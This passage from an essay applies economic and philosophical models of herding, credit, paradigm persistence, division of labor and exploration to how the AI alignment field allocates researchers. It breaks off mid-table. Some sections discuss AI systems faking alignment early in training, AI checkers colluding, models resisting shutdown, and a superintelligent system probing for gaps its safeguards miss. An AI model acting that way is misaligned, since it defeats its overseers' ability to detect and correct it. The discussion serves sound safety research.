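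To apply this to research, suppose that half of all researchers are able and their pilots are right 90 percent of the time, while the other half's pilots are right only 50 percent of the time. Nobody knows which kind they are, and the average pilot is right 70 percent of the time, as before. If an employer later finds out which agenda was better, they will think a researcher who chose it is 64 percent likely to be able, and one who chose the other is 17 percent likely to be. Suppose also that everyone initially thinks A is 60 percent likely to be better. Dana joins A, and Eli's pilot favours B. The two pilots cancel out, so A is still 60 percent likely to be better. Eli can expect the employer to rate him, on average, 45 percent likely to be able if he joins A and 36 percent if he joins B, so he copies Dana.

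That would be fine if the field cared only about how often its members were right. But if few people work on B, Eli might contribute three times as much by correctly choosing B as by correctly choosing A. The field would then prefer him to take the 40 percent chance on B. He has a reason to choose A anyway because his employer rewards him for being right, not for the value of what he adds.

Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding in their model also required able people to make similar mistakes. In *Reputational Herding*, Moreno de Barreda (2011) summarises the idea as able people each seeing part of the same truth while less able people see unrelated noise. People then "share the blame" by agreeing, because a mistake looks more like bad luck than incompetence when able people made it too. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper, showed that this assumption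 is unnecessary. Without it, Eli is indifferent if A and B start exactly even, but herding appears once the starting odds differ, as they did in the example.

Many alignment researchers depend on an employer's or funder's opinion of their ability, so the main assumption probably holds for them. The alignment case differs in that the employer may not learn for many years which agenda was better, and can end up judging researchers by whether they agree instead of whether they succeed. With the same numbers, an employer who sees only that Eli's judgment matches Dana's should think him 57 percent likely to be able, compared with 40 percent if their judgments differ. An employer who suspects copying will give agreement less weight, but copying is hard to detect when people can also agree for good reasons.

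### When credit for being first fails to thin the crowd

In principle, scientific credit should push researchers away from crowded agendas, because under the priority rule the first to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit for it. Strevens argued before 2013 that this brings scientists close to the best distribution across research programmes. In his 2013 paper on herding, he examined how it might go wrong.

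Suppose agenda A has a 60 percent chance of solving a problem and agenda B 30 percent, however many people work on them, and everyone on the winning agenda is equally likely to get the credit. If 60 researchers are seeking credit, 40 will work on A and 20 on B, since each person then has a 1.5 percent chance of getting it. If they all mistakenly think A has a 90 percent chance, 45 will work on A and 15 on B. Competition for credit keeps more people from joining A, but A still has five more than it would if they knew the correct odds. Strevens likewise argues that the "braking effect" may dampen a bias towards one programme, but that some herding remains.

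The wish to avoid crowds can even make herding worse. *Herding driven by the desire to differ* (Heinsalu, 2019) studies people who learn from each other's choices but lose something when they pick a popular option. If someone joins a crowded agenda despite that loss, onlookers can infer that they had strong evidence for it. This makes the choice more informative, so later people may become more likely to follow.

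The priority rule discourages crowding into an agenda only if those who finish second get little reward. This may be true when two alignment groups race for one clear result, but in much of the field, later teams are rewarded too. For example, several teams each showed that another kind of training data causes emergent misalignment, and each could publish a paper. Salaried researchers also get paid whether or not they finish first. The priority rule therefore probably limits crowding less in alignment than in Strevens's account.

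### Writing for the largest audience

Citations reward nearly the opposite of priority, because a paper on a popular topic has more potential citers. *A theory of citations* (Olszewski, 2018) models researchers who choose between two topics. Half choose the topic on which they would do better work, and the other half want citations. A paper's expected citations depend on its quality multiplied by the share of later researchers working on its topic.

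In one of Olszewski's examples, two-thirds of researchers would do their best work on topic X and one-third on topic Y. If everyone worked on their best topic, a researcher seeking citations would choose Y only if their paper on it would be more than twice as good as their paper on X. Some people who are better at Y therefore switch to X, which makes X more popular and increases the incentive to switch. The switching stops when 75 percent of researchers work on X, and at that point a citation-seeker chooses Y only if their paper on it would be more than three times as good. Olszewski also finds that researchers move towards a topic as soon as they expect a breakthrough in it, and that they may write more papers on it then than when the breakthrough happens.

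*Academic Bubbles* (Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero, 2026) models how researchers respond to public bad news about a promising topic. In the model, they abandon the topic at once if they gain nothing from citations. If citations matter enough to their careers, they keep working on it despite the news, because papers on an active topic get cited whether or not the topic turns out to be important.

They tested some of the model's predictions on 857,025 papers about human genes. Genome-wide scans show how many diseases each gene is associated with, which measures its importance independently of how many people have studied it. Among papers on equally important genes, in the same journal and year and with the same principal investigator, those on less-studied genes received about 0.2 fewer citations a year, compared with an average of 2.85. Senior scientists and those employed directly by the US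 National Institutes of Health, who have less to gain from citations, tended to choose less crowded genes. The data support the idea that career incentives cause crowding, but they do not show that geneticists stayed with topics after bad news.

Removing citation rewards could also do harm. In the model, if researchers are rewarded only when a topic finally succeeds, fewer of them take the risk, and perhaps none do. A long-term alignment agenda might need rewards for intermediate work to keep anyone on it.

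Olszewski's result depends on evaluators being unable to compare each paper only with others on the same topic. A specialist alignment funder can do this, because they know that a paper on agent foundations has few potential citers, but a university hiring committee probably can't. In the model, distortion is also greater when people are about equally good at several topics. Researchers who can fine-tune and test language models can switch between experimental agendas fairly easily, so citations should distort their choices more than those of specialised theorists.

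### When the crowd does the hiring

In each of these models, individuals choose what to work on. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) instead models who gets to stay in a field. It assumes two paradigms, or general frameworks for research, one of which describes the world better. Senior scientists train students in their own paradigm and judge candidates for permanent jobs, and nobody changes paradigm. Candidates from the better paradigm produce better work on average, but the judges see the quality of the work imperfectly and slightly favour candidates from their own paradigm.

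Let α be the chance that an unbiased judge rejects a candidate from the better paradigm, and β the chance that the judge accepts one from the worse paradigm. The field's "power" is 1 − β, the chance of rejecting a candidate from the worse paradigm. Bias of size ε multiplies each of α and β by 1 − ε when the judge belongs to the better paradigm, and by 1 + ε when the judge belongs to the worse one. If power is below α + ε/(1+ε), the better paradigm dies out unless its share of senior scientists starts above

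σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / ((α + β)ε)].

If unbiased judges would reject 45 percent of candidates from the better paradigm and 55 percent from the worse, and the bias is 0.2, the threshold is about 22 percent of senior scientists. When only 10 percent hold the better view, its candidates mostly face judges from the other side. Their rejection rate rises to 52 percent and their rivals' falls to 48 percent, so the better paradigm's share keeps shrinking. Without bias, the better paradigm would always win eventually, though more slowly when power was low.

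Good evidence doesn't help if the people judging the work ignore it. Akerlof and Michaillat describe how surgeons kept performing radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer, after statistics published in 1961 showed that survival was no better than with much smaller operations. In 1968 it still made up 86 percent of surgical treatments for the disease. Trainees became breast-cancer surgeons by showing that they could perform the operation, so their promotion didn't depend on whether it was worth performing.

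Akerlof and Michaillat think the model could also describe junior hiring, grants and publication. An earlier version, *Beetles*, applies it to hierarchical organisations, where people with the wrong view can take over the top positions. Alignment clearly meets the assumption of low power on the question of which methods will work for superintelligence. It probably meets the assumption of bias too, though this is inferred from the many other fields in which scientists favour their own school of thought. Where one company employs most of the talent, a single group's preferences can also affect a large share of careers.

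The assumption that nobody changes sides fits alignment less well. Researchers change agendas, and candidates whom one employer rejects can apply to another or to an independent funder. Many agendas are also compatible, so the model fits best where researchers disagree about a basic assumption, such as whether lessons from today's AI systems will carry over to much stronger ones.

In the numerical example, a fairly small improvement in testing would reverse the decline. With 10 percent of senior scientists on the better side, judges would need to reject about 59 percent of candidates from the worse paradigm on merit, instead of 55 percent. If testing improved only when almost nobody was left on the better side, judges would need to reject about 62 percent.

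## How should a field divide its researchers among rival agendas?

A field can gain from having some of its members work on a theory that most of them think is false. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, made the case with an invented episode from eighteenth-century chemistry. Just before noon on 23 April 1787, given the evidence, the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, has a 51 percent chance of being true, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry has a 49 percent chance. At noon, Lavoisier does an experiment that swaps the two figures. If every chemist works on whichever theory is better supported, they all switch when they hear the result. None of them has misread the evidence, but with the odds so close, it is a bad idea for all of them to work on the same theory, before or after noon.

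Kitcher grants that chemists can believe one theory and work on another, but points out that someone who cares only about their own true beliefs has no reason to develop a theory that is probably false. They have a reason once they care about what the whole community will learn and can see that others are already working on the likelier theory. One of Kitcher's real examples is Alexander du Toit, a geologist who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Geology benefited from du Toit's persistence, even if it was unreasonable of him to persist.

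Kitcher also gives a condition for when a field should divide. Let q be the chance that the favoured theory is true, and suppose its only rival is true otherwise. If everyone works on the favourite, the field gains 1 if it is true and loses 1 if it is false, so the expected gain is 2q − 1. If enough researchers work on each theory, they have a chance p of solving the true theory's problems and settling the matter. That outcome is worth v, which is less than 1 because some of them spent their time on the false theory. Dividing is better when pv is greater than 2q − 1. With p at 0.8 and v at 0.75, for example, the field should divide unless the favourite is more than 80 percent likely to be true.

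### Can competition for credit produce the right division?

Nobody assigns scientists to theories, so something else has to spread them out. Kitcher suggested that ambition might do it. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained the priority rule, which rewards only the first discoverer, as a way to divide scientists efficiently among research programmes. He argued that it works especially well when a second success would add little.

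A second team's success often adds something too, because the first team makes the whole contribution only if its finding holds up, as Romero (2017) points out in *Novelty vs. Replicability*. Scientists at the biotechnology firm Amgen could replicate only 11 percent of 53 landmark cancer studies, and other researchers had cited the studies that failed to replicate about as often as those that succeeded. Rewarding researchers for being first therefore leaves too few of them checking results, even if it spreads them well across new projects.

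In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) question whether credit for a discovery goes to the right person. No central body awards credit. Scientists credit whoever they hear about, and news spreads faster from people with many contacts. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but John Bell, who found it again in 1964, got the credit.

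Rubin and Schneider simulated networks of 100 scientists in which newcomers prefer to link to well-connected colleagues. When two scientists make the same discovery, each of the others credits the one they hear about, and a scientist credited by two-thirds of the field wins the prestige. Members of the group that entered the field earlier won 42 percent of contests against equally able members of a later group, and lost 17 percent. Newcomers then chose between two research programmes, partly by how often people like them had recently received credit in each. The field started at the best division, 70 to 30, but quickly drifted away from it.

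This drift might do little harm. In their model, the stronger programme succeeds with probability n/(n+10) if it has n people, and the weaker one with probability m/(m+50) if it has m. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92.2 percent with 70 people on the stronger programme and 30 on the weaker, and 91.7 percent if the split is 50 to 50 or 90 to 10. Credit can lead researchers to divide themselves badly, but the harm depends on how quickly the chance of success falls as the division gets worse.

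### Where the next researcher adds most

To maximise its chance of success, a field should send each researcher to the agenda where they would raise that chance most, given who is already there. Suppose that 100 researchers can work on two rival agendas, A and B, and that at most one of the agendas can succeed. With a people on A and b people on B, the chances of success are

- 0.3(1 − e^(−a/30)) for A,
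- 0.1(1 − e^(−b/30)) for B.

A's chance can't exceed 30 percent and B's can't exceed 10 percent, however many people join. Each new person on an agenda adds less than the one before. The first person on A adds 0.98 percentage points, and the first on B would add only 0.33, so the early researchers should all join A. After 33 people have joined A, the next would add no more there than the first would on B. From then on, the field should add people to both agendas equally. This is a special case of a formula of Kitcher's, which gives the best number for A as (100 + 30 ln(0.3/0.1))/2, or about 66.

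With 66 researchers on A and 34 on B, the field has a 33 percent chance of success, compared with 29 percent if all 100 work on A. If they all work on A, the hundredth adds only 0.04 percentage points, and would add about nine times as much by being the first to work on B. But a field of 33 people or fewer should put everyone on A.

If everyone on the successful agenda is equally likely to win the prize, people who want it will not reach a 66 to 34 split. Each of them compares the agendas' average chances of success per person, but the field would do better if they compared how much one more person would add to each. Kitcher shows that prize-seekers divide roughly in proportion to the agendas' prospects, which would be 75 to 25 here, if success responds quickly to effort. In this example it responds too slowly, and they keep moving until the split is 95 to 5. The field's chance of success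 is then 30.3 percent, so competition for the prize achieves less than a third of the possible gain.

To move researchers to a 66 to 34 split, a solution through B would have to earn about twice as much credit as one through A, even though the two would be worth the same to everyone else. *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* (2022) proves, in a more general model, that some ways of giving credit out of proportion to a project's importance lead researchers who seek credit to divide themselves among projects in the best way. A funder could do something similar by paying more for work on B.

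Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, notes that models of this type assume researchers know every project's prospects and where everyone else works. Nobody knows such figures for alignment agendas. But in this example, mistakes about the ranking matter little. If the field got the ranking backwards and put 34 people on A and 66 on B, its chance of success would be 29.2 percent, still slightly better than with everyone on A.

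### When an agenda needs a critical mass

Suppose an agenda yields nothing from its first 40 researchers, perhaps because they have to build tools or train large models before anyone can get a result. Beyond 40, returns diminish as before, so A's chance of success is 0.3(1 − e^(−(a−40)/30)), and B's changes in the same way. With everyone on A, the field has a 26 percent chance of success. Any split gives less, and a 66 to 34 split gives only 17 percent, because 34 people are too few for B to yield anything.

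Kitcher also considered agendas whose returns rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Such an agenda's chance of success is its maximum chance multiplied by 3x² − 2x³, where x is the number of people working on it divided by the number it can use. The table compares four kinds of returns, with the maximum chances still 30 percent for A and 10 percent for B.

| How success depends on the number of people | Best division (A to B) | Chance of success at best division | Chance with everyone on A | Chance with an even split |
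|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person adds less than the one before | 66 to 34 | 33% | 29% | 32% |
| Slow, fast, slow, with room for 70 people | 64 to 36 | 35% | 30% | 32% |
| Slow, fast, slow, with room for 100 people | 100 to 0 | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Nothing from the first 40, then each adds less | 100 to 0 | 26% | 26% | 11% |

The ranking of the agendas is the same in every row, but the best policy ranges from a substantial split to no split. Changing the maximum chances has less effect. If they were 25 and 15 percent, the best division in the first row would move only from 66–34 to 58–42. With the 40-person requirement, the field should concentrate on one agenda even if both had a maximum of 20 percent, though either would then do equally well. So before arguing about which agenda is best, a field should find out how much each could achieve with only a few people.

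Despite the 40-person requirement, splitting between the two agendas starts to improve a field's chance of success at about 150 people. With 200, the best division is about 116 to 84, which raises the chance from 30 percent to 35 percent. But if all 200 start on A, nobody can improve the field's chance by moving alone, and at least 42 would have to move together. Kitcher thought powerful laboratory directors could help here, because they can take their whole group to a new method. In alignment, a large company or funder could do the same, while advising individuals to work on something neglected would probably achieve little.

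Alignment agendas surely differ in how many researchers they need. A theorist working alone can make progress in agent foundations, but one person can't do much on an agenda that requires training a new kind of AI system from scratch. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues more generally that a good division of labor depends on institutions inside and outside science as well as on an invisible hand.

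### When rival projects are too similar

Adding another project helps less if it is likely to fail whenever the existing ones do. A field that wants variety therefore needs projects based on different assumptions, and competition may not produce them.

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) proved that, under certain assumptions, competing teams choose projects that are too similar. In their main model, two teams each choose a project from a range. The closer their choices, the more likely the projects are to do well or badly together. Unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better result, and the team that produces it takes the whole reward. The finding also holds in a simpler version where each project either succeeds or fails.

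Suppose two teams are using a popular approach that has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, each team is equally likely to win the prize, so each has a 25 percent chance of winning. If one team switched to an independent approach with a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that somebody solves the problem would rise from 50 to 65 percent. But the switching team's own chance of winning would fall to 22.5 percent, while its rival's would rise to 42.5 percent. The team therefore stays where it is, because the whole benefit of switching would go to its rival.

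If the unusual approach worked 40 percent of the time, the team would switch, because its chance of winning would rise to 30 percent. Competition therefore produces too much similarity only when being different puts a team at a disadvantage. This helps to explain why Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society wants similar projects for their own sake. Dasgupta and Maskin also allow an exception for increasing returns, where the field should pursue only one project if the gains from scale exceed the benefits of diversification.

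*The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) presents a model in which a merger reduces both the duplication and the variety of research projects, while stronger competition increases variety. If alignment research became concentrated in fewer organisations, the field might therefore repeat less work but also try fewer approaches.

Giving researchers different starting ideas may not keep their work different either. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes teams of five AI agents looking for ways to protect a small language model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safety training. Some teams received no human idea, some received one to share, and some received a different one for each agent. Over seven runs of each kind, the teams with five ideas did no better than the others, because their proposals converged on similar methods.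 This evidence comes from AI agents working on one narrow problem, but a funder who pays for five starting points should still check a year later whether there are still five different agendas.

### Which alignment techniques fail together?

Many developers now plan to use several safety techniques at once, so that one can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how often the same conditions would defeat several techniques. They chose seven techniques. Besides debate and Scientist AI, these were:

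- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers;
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which uses an AI's ratings, guided by written principles;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model;
- representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns that a model uses for concepts such as honesty;
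- iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results.

Dung and Mai then considered seven conditions that might make a technique fail. Developers might refuse to use it because it costs money or reduces performance. AI capabilities might become extreme or advance in sudden jumps. Models might start pretending to be aligned early in training. AI systems meant to check each other might collude. Someone might create the conditions for emergent misalignment, deliberately or by accident. Judging an answer might be almost as hard as producing it. Finally, a model might generalise from its alignment training in a dangerous way. They judged each case using argument and published research, without running experiments.

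In the table, "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique. "Conflicting" marks the three cases where Dung and Mai's summary table doesn't match their discussion.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
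| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | conflicting | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | conflicting | conflicting | no | no | yes |

The cheap methods that fit easily into current training share the most failure conditions. Every condition that could make RLHF fail could also make RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation fail, so a developer who used all three might be little safer than one who used RLHF alone. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, bad generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore recommend much more research on fitting debate into standard training. They also favour Scientist AI, but they expect its cost to deter private companies and so suggest public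 funding.

The table can't show how likely each condition is, or how badly it would damage a technique. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so counting the entries doesn't rank the techniques by safety. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they left out monitoring and other protections against AI systems that developers have failed to align.

Some entries are also open to dispute. The table lists representation engineering as a likely protection against emergent misalignment because researchers had traced that problem to "evil" persona features inside models, but Li and colleagues have since challenged this explanation. If they are right, representation engineering may share more failures with the cheap methods than the table shows.

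### One solution or several safeguards?

The best portfolio depends on whether a field needs one complete solution or can combine partial ones. Suppose an existing safeguard misses 10 percent of dangerous cases, and a group of new researchers could work on one of three projects:

- a long shot with a 5 percent chance of catching every case, and otherwise no benefit;
- an improvement to the existing safeguard that would reduce its misses to 8 percent;
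- a mediocre new safeguard that would catch half of whatever the existing one misses.

If anything short of a complete solution is useless, only the long shot is worth doing. If every prevented failure counts, the mediocre safeguard is better because it reduces expected misses to 5 percent, while the long shot reduces them only to 9.5 percent. A field that needs one complete solution should therefore look for agendas that might solve the whole problem, even if they probably won't. If it combines safeguards instead, it should look for agendas that catch what its current methods miss, even if none would be good enough alone.

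The best way to divide researchers between two safeguards depends on how much the cases they catch overlap. Suppose 100 researchers can work on two safeguards, which could catch at most 60 and 40 percent of dangerous cases, with the same diminishing returns as in the first two-agenda example. If the weaker safeguard catches only cases that the stronger one also catches, everyone should work on the stronger one, which will then catch 58 percent. If the two catch cases independently, the best division is about 62 researchers on the stronger and 38 on the weaker, and together the safeguards catch 66 percent. If they catch entirely different cases, the best division is about 56 to 44, and they catch 81 percent.

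Dung and Mai use a simple calculation to show why it matters whether safeguards fail together. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, and do so independently, all ten fail at once in one of every ten billion cases. If they always fail together, all ten fail in 10 percent of cases, the same rate as a single safeguard.

Real safeguards probably fall in between. Suppose each still fails 10 percent of the time, including 2 percent of cases in which a common condition, such as early deception, defeats all of them. Two safeguards then fail together 2.7 percent of the time and three 2.1 percent, and adding more of the same kind cannot bring the rate below 2 percent. Adding a different kind of safeguard to the first two would reduce the joint failure rate from 2.7 to 0.8 percent, even if it failed 30 percent of the time, provided it failed independently of them. Once a field has two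 or three good methods of one kind, it may gain more from a worse method of another kind than from another good one of the same kind.

Stacking works only if developers can use the methods together. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering are easy to combine with today's training. Dung and Mai think it will take substantial research to learn whether Scientist AI can be added. They also see a benefit in methods that can't be combined, since developers could keep one in reserve and switch to it if, for example, models began to resist being shut down.

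Agendas can also work against each other. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that a measure can promote alignment in one sense and be counterproductive in another, because researchers have different threats and values in mind. Adding that measure to the others could then make the combination worse by some researchers' standards.

Alignment probably needs both kinds of portfolio. Current models mostly fail by accident or because users trick them, so each partial safeguard clearly adds protection. But a superintelligent system that was trying to get past its safeguards could search for a case that all of them miss. The more likely researchers think such a system is, the more the field should invest in agendas that might prevent a model from having that aim.

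### Should people work on agendas they think are worse?

Someone might object that diversifying for its own sake moves researchers from work they believe in to work they don't. If many capable people have examined the options and independently reached the same conclusion, their agreement is evidence, and diversifying anyway would ignore it. People also tend to do worse work on ideas they find unconvincing.

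The two-agenda example already accounts for the evidence from researchers' agreement. Everyone in it knows that A has three times B's prospects, and the field should still put 34 people on B. Those 34 can think A is the better agenda and choose B anyway, if they see that A already has 66 people and that they would add at least as much on B.

Splitting the field remains worthwhile despite a large loss of motivation, at least when returns diminish from the start. If everyone who worked on B were only half as productive as they would be on A, the best division would still be about 69 to 31, although the benefit of splitting would fall by about half. Moving the first person to B would stop being worthwhile only if they were about a tenth as productive there. Researchers also disagree about agendas, so a funder can often staff B with people who already believe in it.

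The objection holds for agendas with very poor prospects. If B's maximum chance of success were 1 percent instead of 10, the hundredth researcher on A would add slightly more than the first could on B, so nobody should work on B. The objection also holds when an agenda needs 40 people and the field can spare only ten, however enthusiastic they are.

These calculations treat each agenda's prospects as fixed and known. But a few researchers working on a doubtful agenda may discover that it is better than anyone thought, which gives a field another reason to try it early and to reassign researchers later.

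## When should a field keep exploring, and when should it commit?

A field that divides its researchers well this year may need to move them next year, after it has learned more about each agenda. But testing an agenda of unknown value takes time away from the best one found so far, and the result is useful only if enough time remains to act on it.

### The multi-armed bandit

Statisticians call this choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines that pay out at different rates, and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. Playing a machine that looks worse probably costs money, but a gambler who plays only the one that looks best may miss a better one.

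Suppose a research team can work on either a known agenda, which yields 0.3 units of progress a year, or an untested one. The untested agenda has a 20 percent chance of yielding 1 unit a year and otherwise yields nothing, and the team must work on it for k years to find out which. Its expected yield is 0.2 units a year, so a team that considered only the present would never try it.

During the test, the team loses an expected 0.1 units a year. Afterwards, it has a 20 percent chance of producing 0.7 units a year more than before the test. If the test fails, the team goes back to the known agenda, so the expected gain after the test is 0.14 units a year. With T years left in total, testing increases expected progress if 0.14(T − k) is greater than 0.1k, which means T must be greater than about 1.7k. The table gives the team's expected progress.

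| Years left | Known agenda only | One-year test first | Three-year test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.40 (time runs out during the test) |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 1.04 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 2.40 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 4.16 | 3.68 |

A one-year test is worth running if more than about 21 months remain, and a three-year test if a little over five years remain. This matters to people who expect transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) within a few years. If research stopped being useful in March 2028, the earliest of the company leaders' dates mentioned above, a team starting in December 2026 would have 15 months, too few even for the one-year test. If it stopped being useful at the end of 2030, the team would have four years, enough for the one-year test but not the three-year one. People who expect little time should therefore give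 up slow tests first, and look for quicker ways to judge neglected agendas before dismissing them.

Unlike a single team, a field can test a new agenda without stopping its other work. If a tenth of its researchers can run the test as quickly as a single team could, and everyone moves to the new agenda if it succeeds, testing is worthwhile when the time remaining is more than about 1.07 times the length of the test. That is 13 months for the one-year test and just over three years for the three-year test. But if the other researchers needed an unproductive year of retraining, they should switch only if at least 17 months remained when the result came in.

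The example also assumes the test gives the right answer, which is optimistic for alignment. If it were right 70 percent of the time, and nobody learned anything more afterwards, a success would raise the chance that the agenda was good from 20 to 37 percent. A team working alone would then need 4.8k years for the test to be worthwhile, or nearly five years for a one-year test. A field that assigned a tenth of its researchers to the test would need only about 1.4k years.

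In 1979 the statistician John Gittins published an exact solution for a gambler who plays one slot machine at a time, when the machines are independent and the gambler discounts future winnings at a constant rate. The gambler should always play the machine with the highest Gittins index, a number that depends only on what the gambler knows about that machine. A machine's index is the guaranteed payment per round that would make the gambler indifferent between taking that payment from now on and playing the machine with the option of switching to the payment later.

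The constant rate can represent a constant yearly chance that time runs out. If d is the chance of still having time the following year and the test takes k years, the untested agenda's index is 0.2/(1 − 0.8dᵏ). With a 20 percent yearly chance of running out of time, the index is 0.56 for a one-year test and 0.34 for a three-year test, both above the known agenda's 0.3. With a 50 percent chance, the indices are 0.33 and 0.22, so only the one-year test is worthwhile.

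In the 20 percent case, the expected time left is five years. A three-year test is worthwhile here because the team may have much longer, but it would not be worthwhile if the team knew it had exactly five years. Someone who thinks transformative AI will probably arrive soon can therefore still have good reason to support some slow tests.

### Why researchers explore too little on their own

A gambler who tests a slot machine gets the whole benefit of what they learn, but researchers publish their results, so others benefit without running the test themselves.

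In a field of ten groups like the team above, with five years left, only one group needs to run a three-year test. That group loses an expected 0.3 units during the test and gains 0.28 in the two years after it, so it ends up slightly worse off. The other nine gain 0.28 each. The field would produce a sixth more with the test than without it, but no group has a reason to run it. With six years left, a group would run the test if no other group was going to, but it would still rather wait for another group to run it.

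Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, found the same problem in a model where a risky option may pay off after a random delay. Players experiment too little in every equilibrium in which their strategies depend only on their current beliefs. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, had people play a game of this kind. The players' behaviour was consistent with free-riding, though it also included frequent switching and some "lonely pioneers".

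Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, used simulations to challenge the idea that science does best when institutions leave scientists alone. In their simulations, eight scientists repeatedly choose between two actions. One always yields 0. The other yields normally distributed results with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9, so it is better on average but very unreliable. Each scientist usually takes the action that has done better so far in their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. With probability ε, they explore by taking the other action. The scientists are either connected in a ring, where each sees two neighbours' results, or all connected to each other.

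When ε was low, the scientists in the ring had higher average payoffs than the fully connected scientists, but as ε increased, the fully connected scientists overtook them. Kummerfeld and Zollman also argue that individuals have too little incentive to explore, since each would like the others to do it. They conclude that actively encouraging unpopular, risky science would sometimes improve results.

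*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reports a replication in which each scientist tries the chosen action 50 times per round. The average of 50 tries of the better action is below zero 22 percent of the time. If all eight scientists see such a result early, they may all switch to the action that yields 0. Trying that action gives them no new information about the better one, so they can discover their mistake only if someone explores. At least one of the eight explores in 34 percent of rounds if ε is 5 percent, and in 97 percent if ε is 35 percent.

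But at 35 percent, each scientist spends about a third of their time on the action they think is worse. If one of them stopped exploring, the other seven would still provide a test in 95 percent of rounds. That scientist would save a lot of effort and lose almost no information, so if all eight reasoned this way, nobody would explore.

Scientists may also avoid risk because nobody can see how much they take. Gross and Bergstrom (2024) modelled scientists whose rewards depend on the advances they produce, not directly on their effort or the risk they accept. An institution that sees only a failed project can't easily tell whether the researcher took a sensible risk or did little work.

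Even if some researchers like taking risks, they may leave few successors. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated 100 laboratories, about half conservative and half risk-taking. Conservative projects succeeded 80 percent of the time and earned 1 unit of credit. Risky projects failed more often but earned between 2 and 20 units when they succeeded. Old laboratories closed, and students from the laboratories with the most credit founded new ones. Risk-takers did well if students inherited their adviser's success rate, because the few very successful risk-takers trained much of the next generation. If success at risky work was hard to pass on, conservative laboratories tended to take over. A theoretical alignment agenda that depends on its founder's unusual insight could be displaced in this way, whereas an experimental team can more easily teach newcomers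 its methods.

### Would sharing fewer results help?

Kummerfeld and Zollman's ring is an example of a surprising result from Zollman (2007), that a community becomes more reliable when its members see fewer of each other's results. In the 2007 model, scientists compare an established method that works 50 percent of the time with a new one that works 50.1 percent of the time, but they don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, everyone tries the method they think is better 1,000 times, then uses Bayes' rule to update on their own results and their neighbours'. If everyone switches to the established method, they stop learning about the new one and never correct the mistake.

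Simulated communities with more connections agreed faster but were less likely to settle on the better method. When everyone sees everyone else's results, a run of bad luck can lead the whole community to abandon the better method at once. In a sparse network, those results reach only a few people, and others keep testing. Zollman (2010), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, used the term transient diversity for a spread of approaches that lasts long enough to test them and then gives way to agreement. More extreme starting beliefs can also produce it, because people who hold them take longer to change their minds. But if people are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may take a very long time to agree.

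Rosenstock and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations for each of many versions of the 2007 model and found that the effect holds only in a narrow range of conditions. With ten scientists and 1,000 tries per round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the better method worked 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent. In the original model, about 46 percent of batches from the better method make it look worse than the alternative. That falls to about 25 percent at 51 percent and about 5 percent at 52.5 percent, so the misleading results that the ring protects against are much rarer.

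The effect was also weaker in larger communities and when each scientist collected more data per round. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, the fully connected community found the better method in 99.12 percent of simulations and the ring found it in all of them. However, the fully connected community took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977 for the ring. Both of Kummerfeld and Zollman's findings about networks weakened when the better action was easier to recognise.

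Some questions in alignment, such as which methods will work on superintelligence, may be difficult enough to fall within the narrow range where sharing less helps, especially in such a small field. On easier questions, such as whether a method reduces misbehaviour in a current model, withholding results would probably only slow people down. Even for difficult questions, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than reducing communication. Some people can keep testing the less promising option, or the field can demand more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. Both let everyone use all the evidence.

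Nakajima (2026), in *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, shows more directly that people can share information without all doing the same thing. A prize is in one of sixteen boxes. Eight searchers each get a clue that names the right box 20 percent of the time, and each can open one box.

| How the searchers choose | Chance that someone finds the prize |
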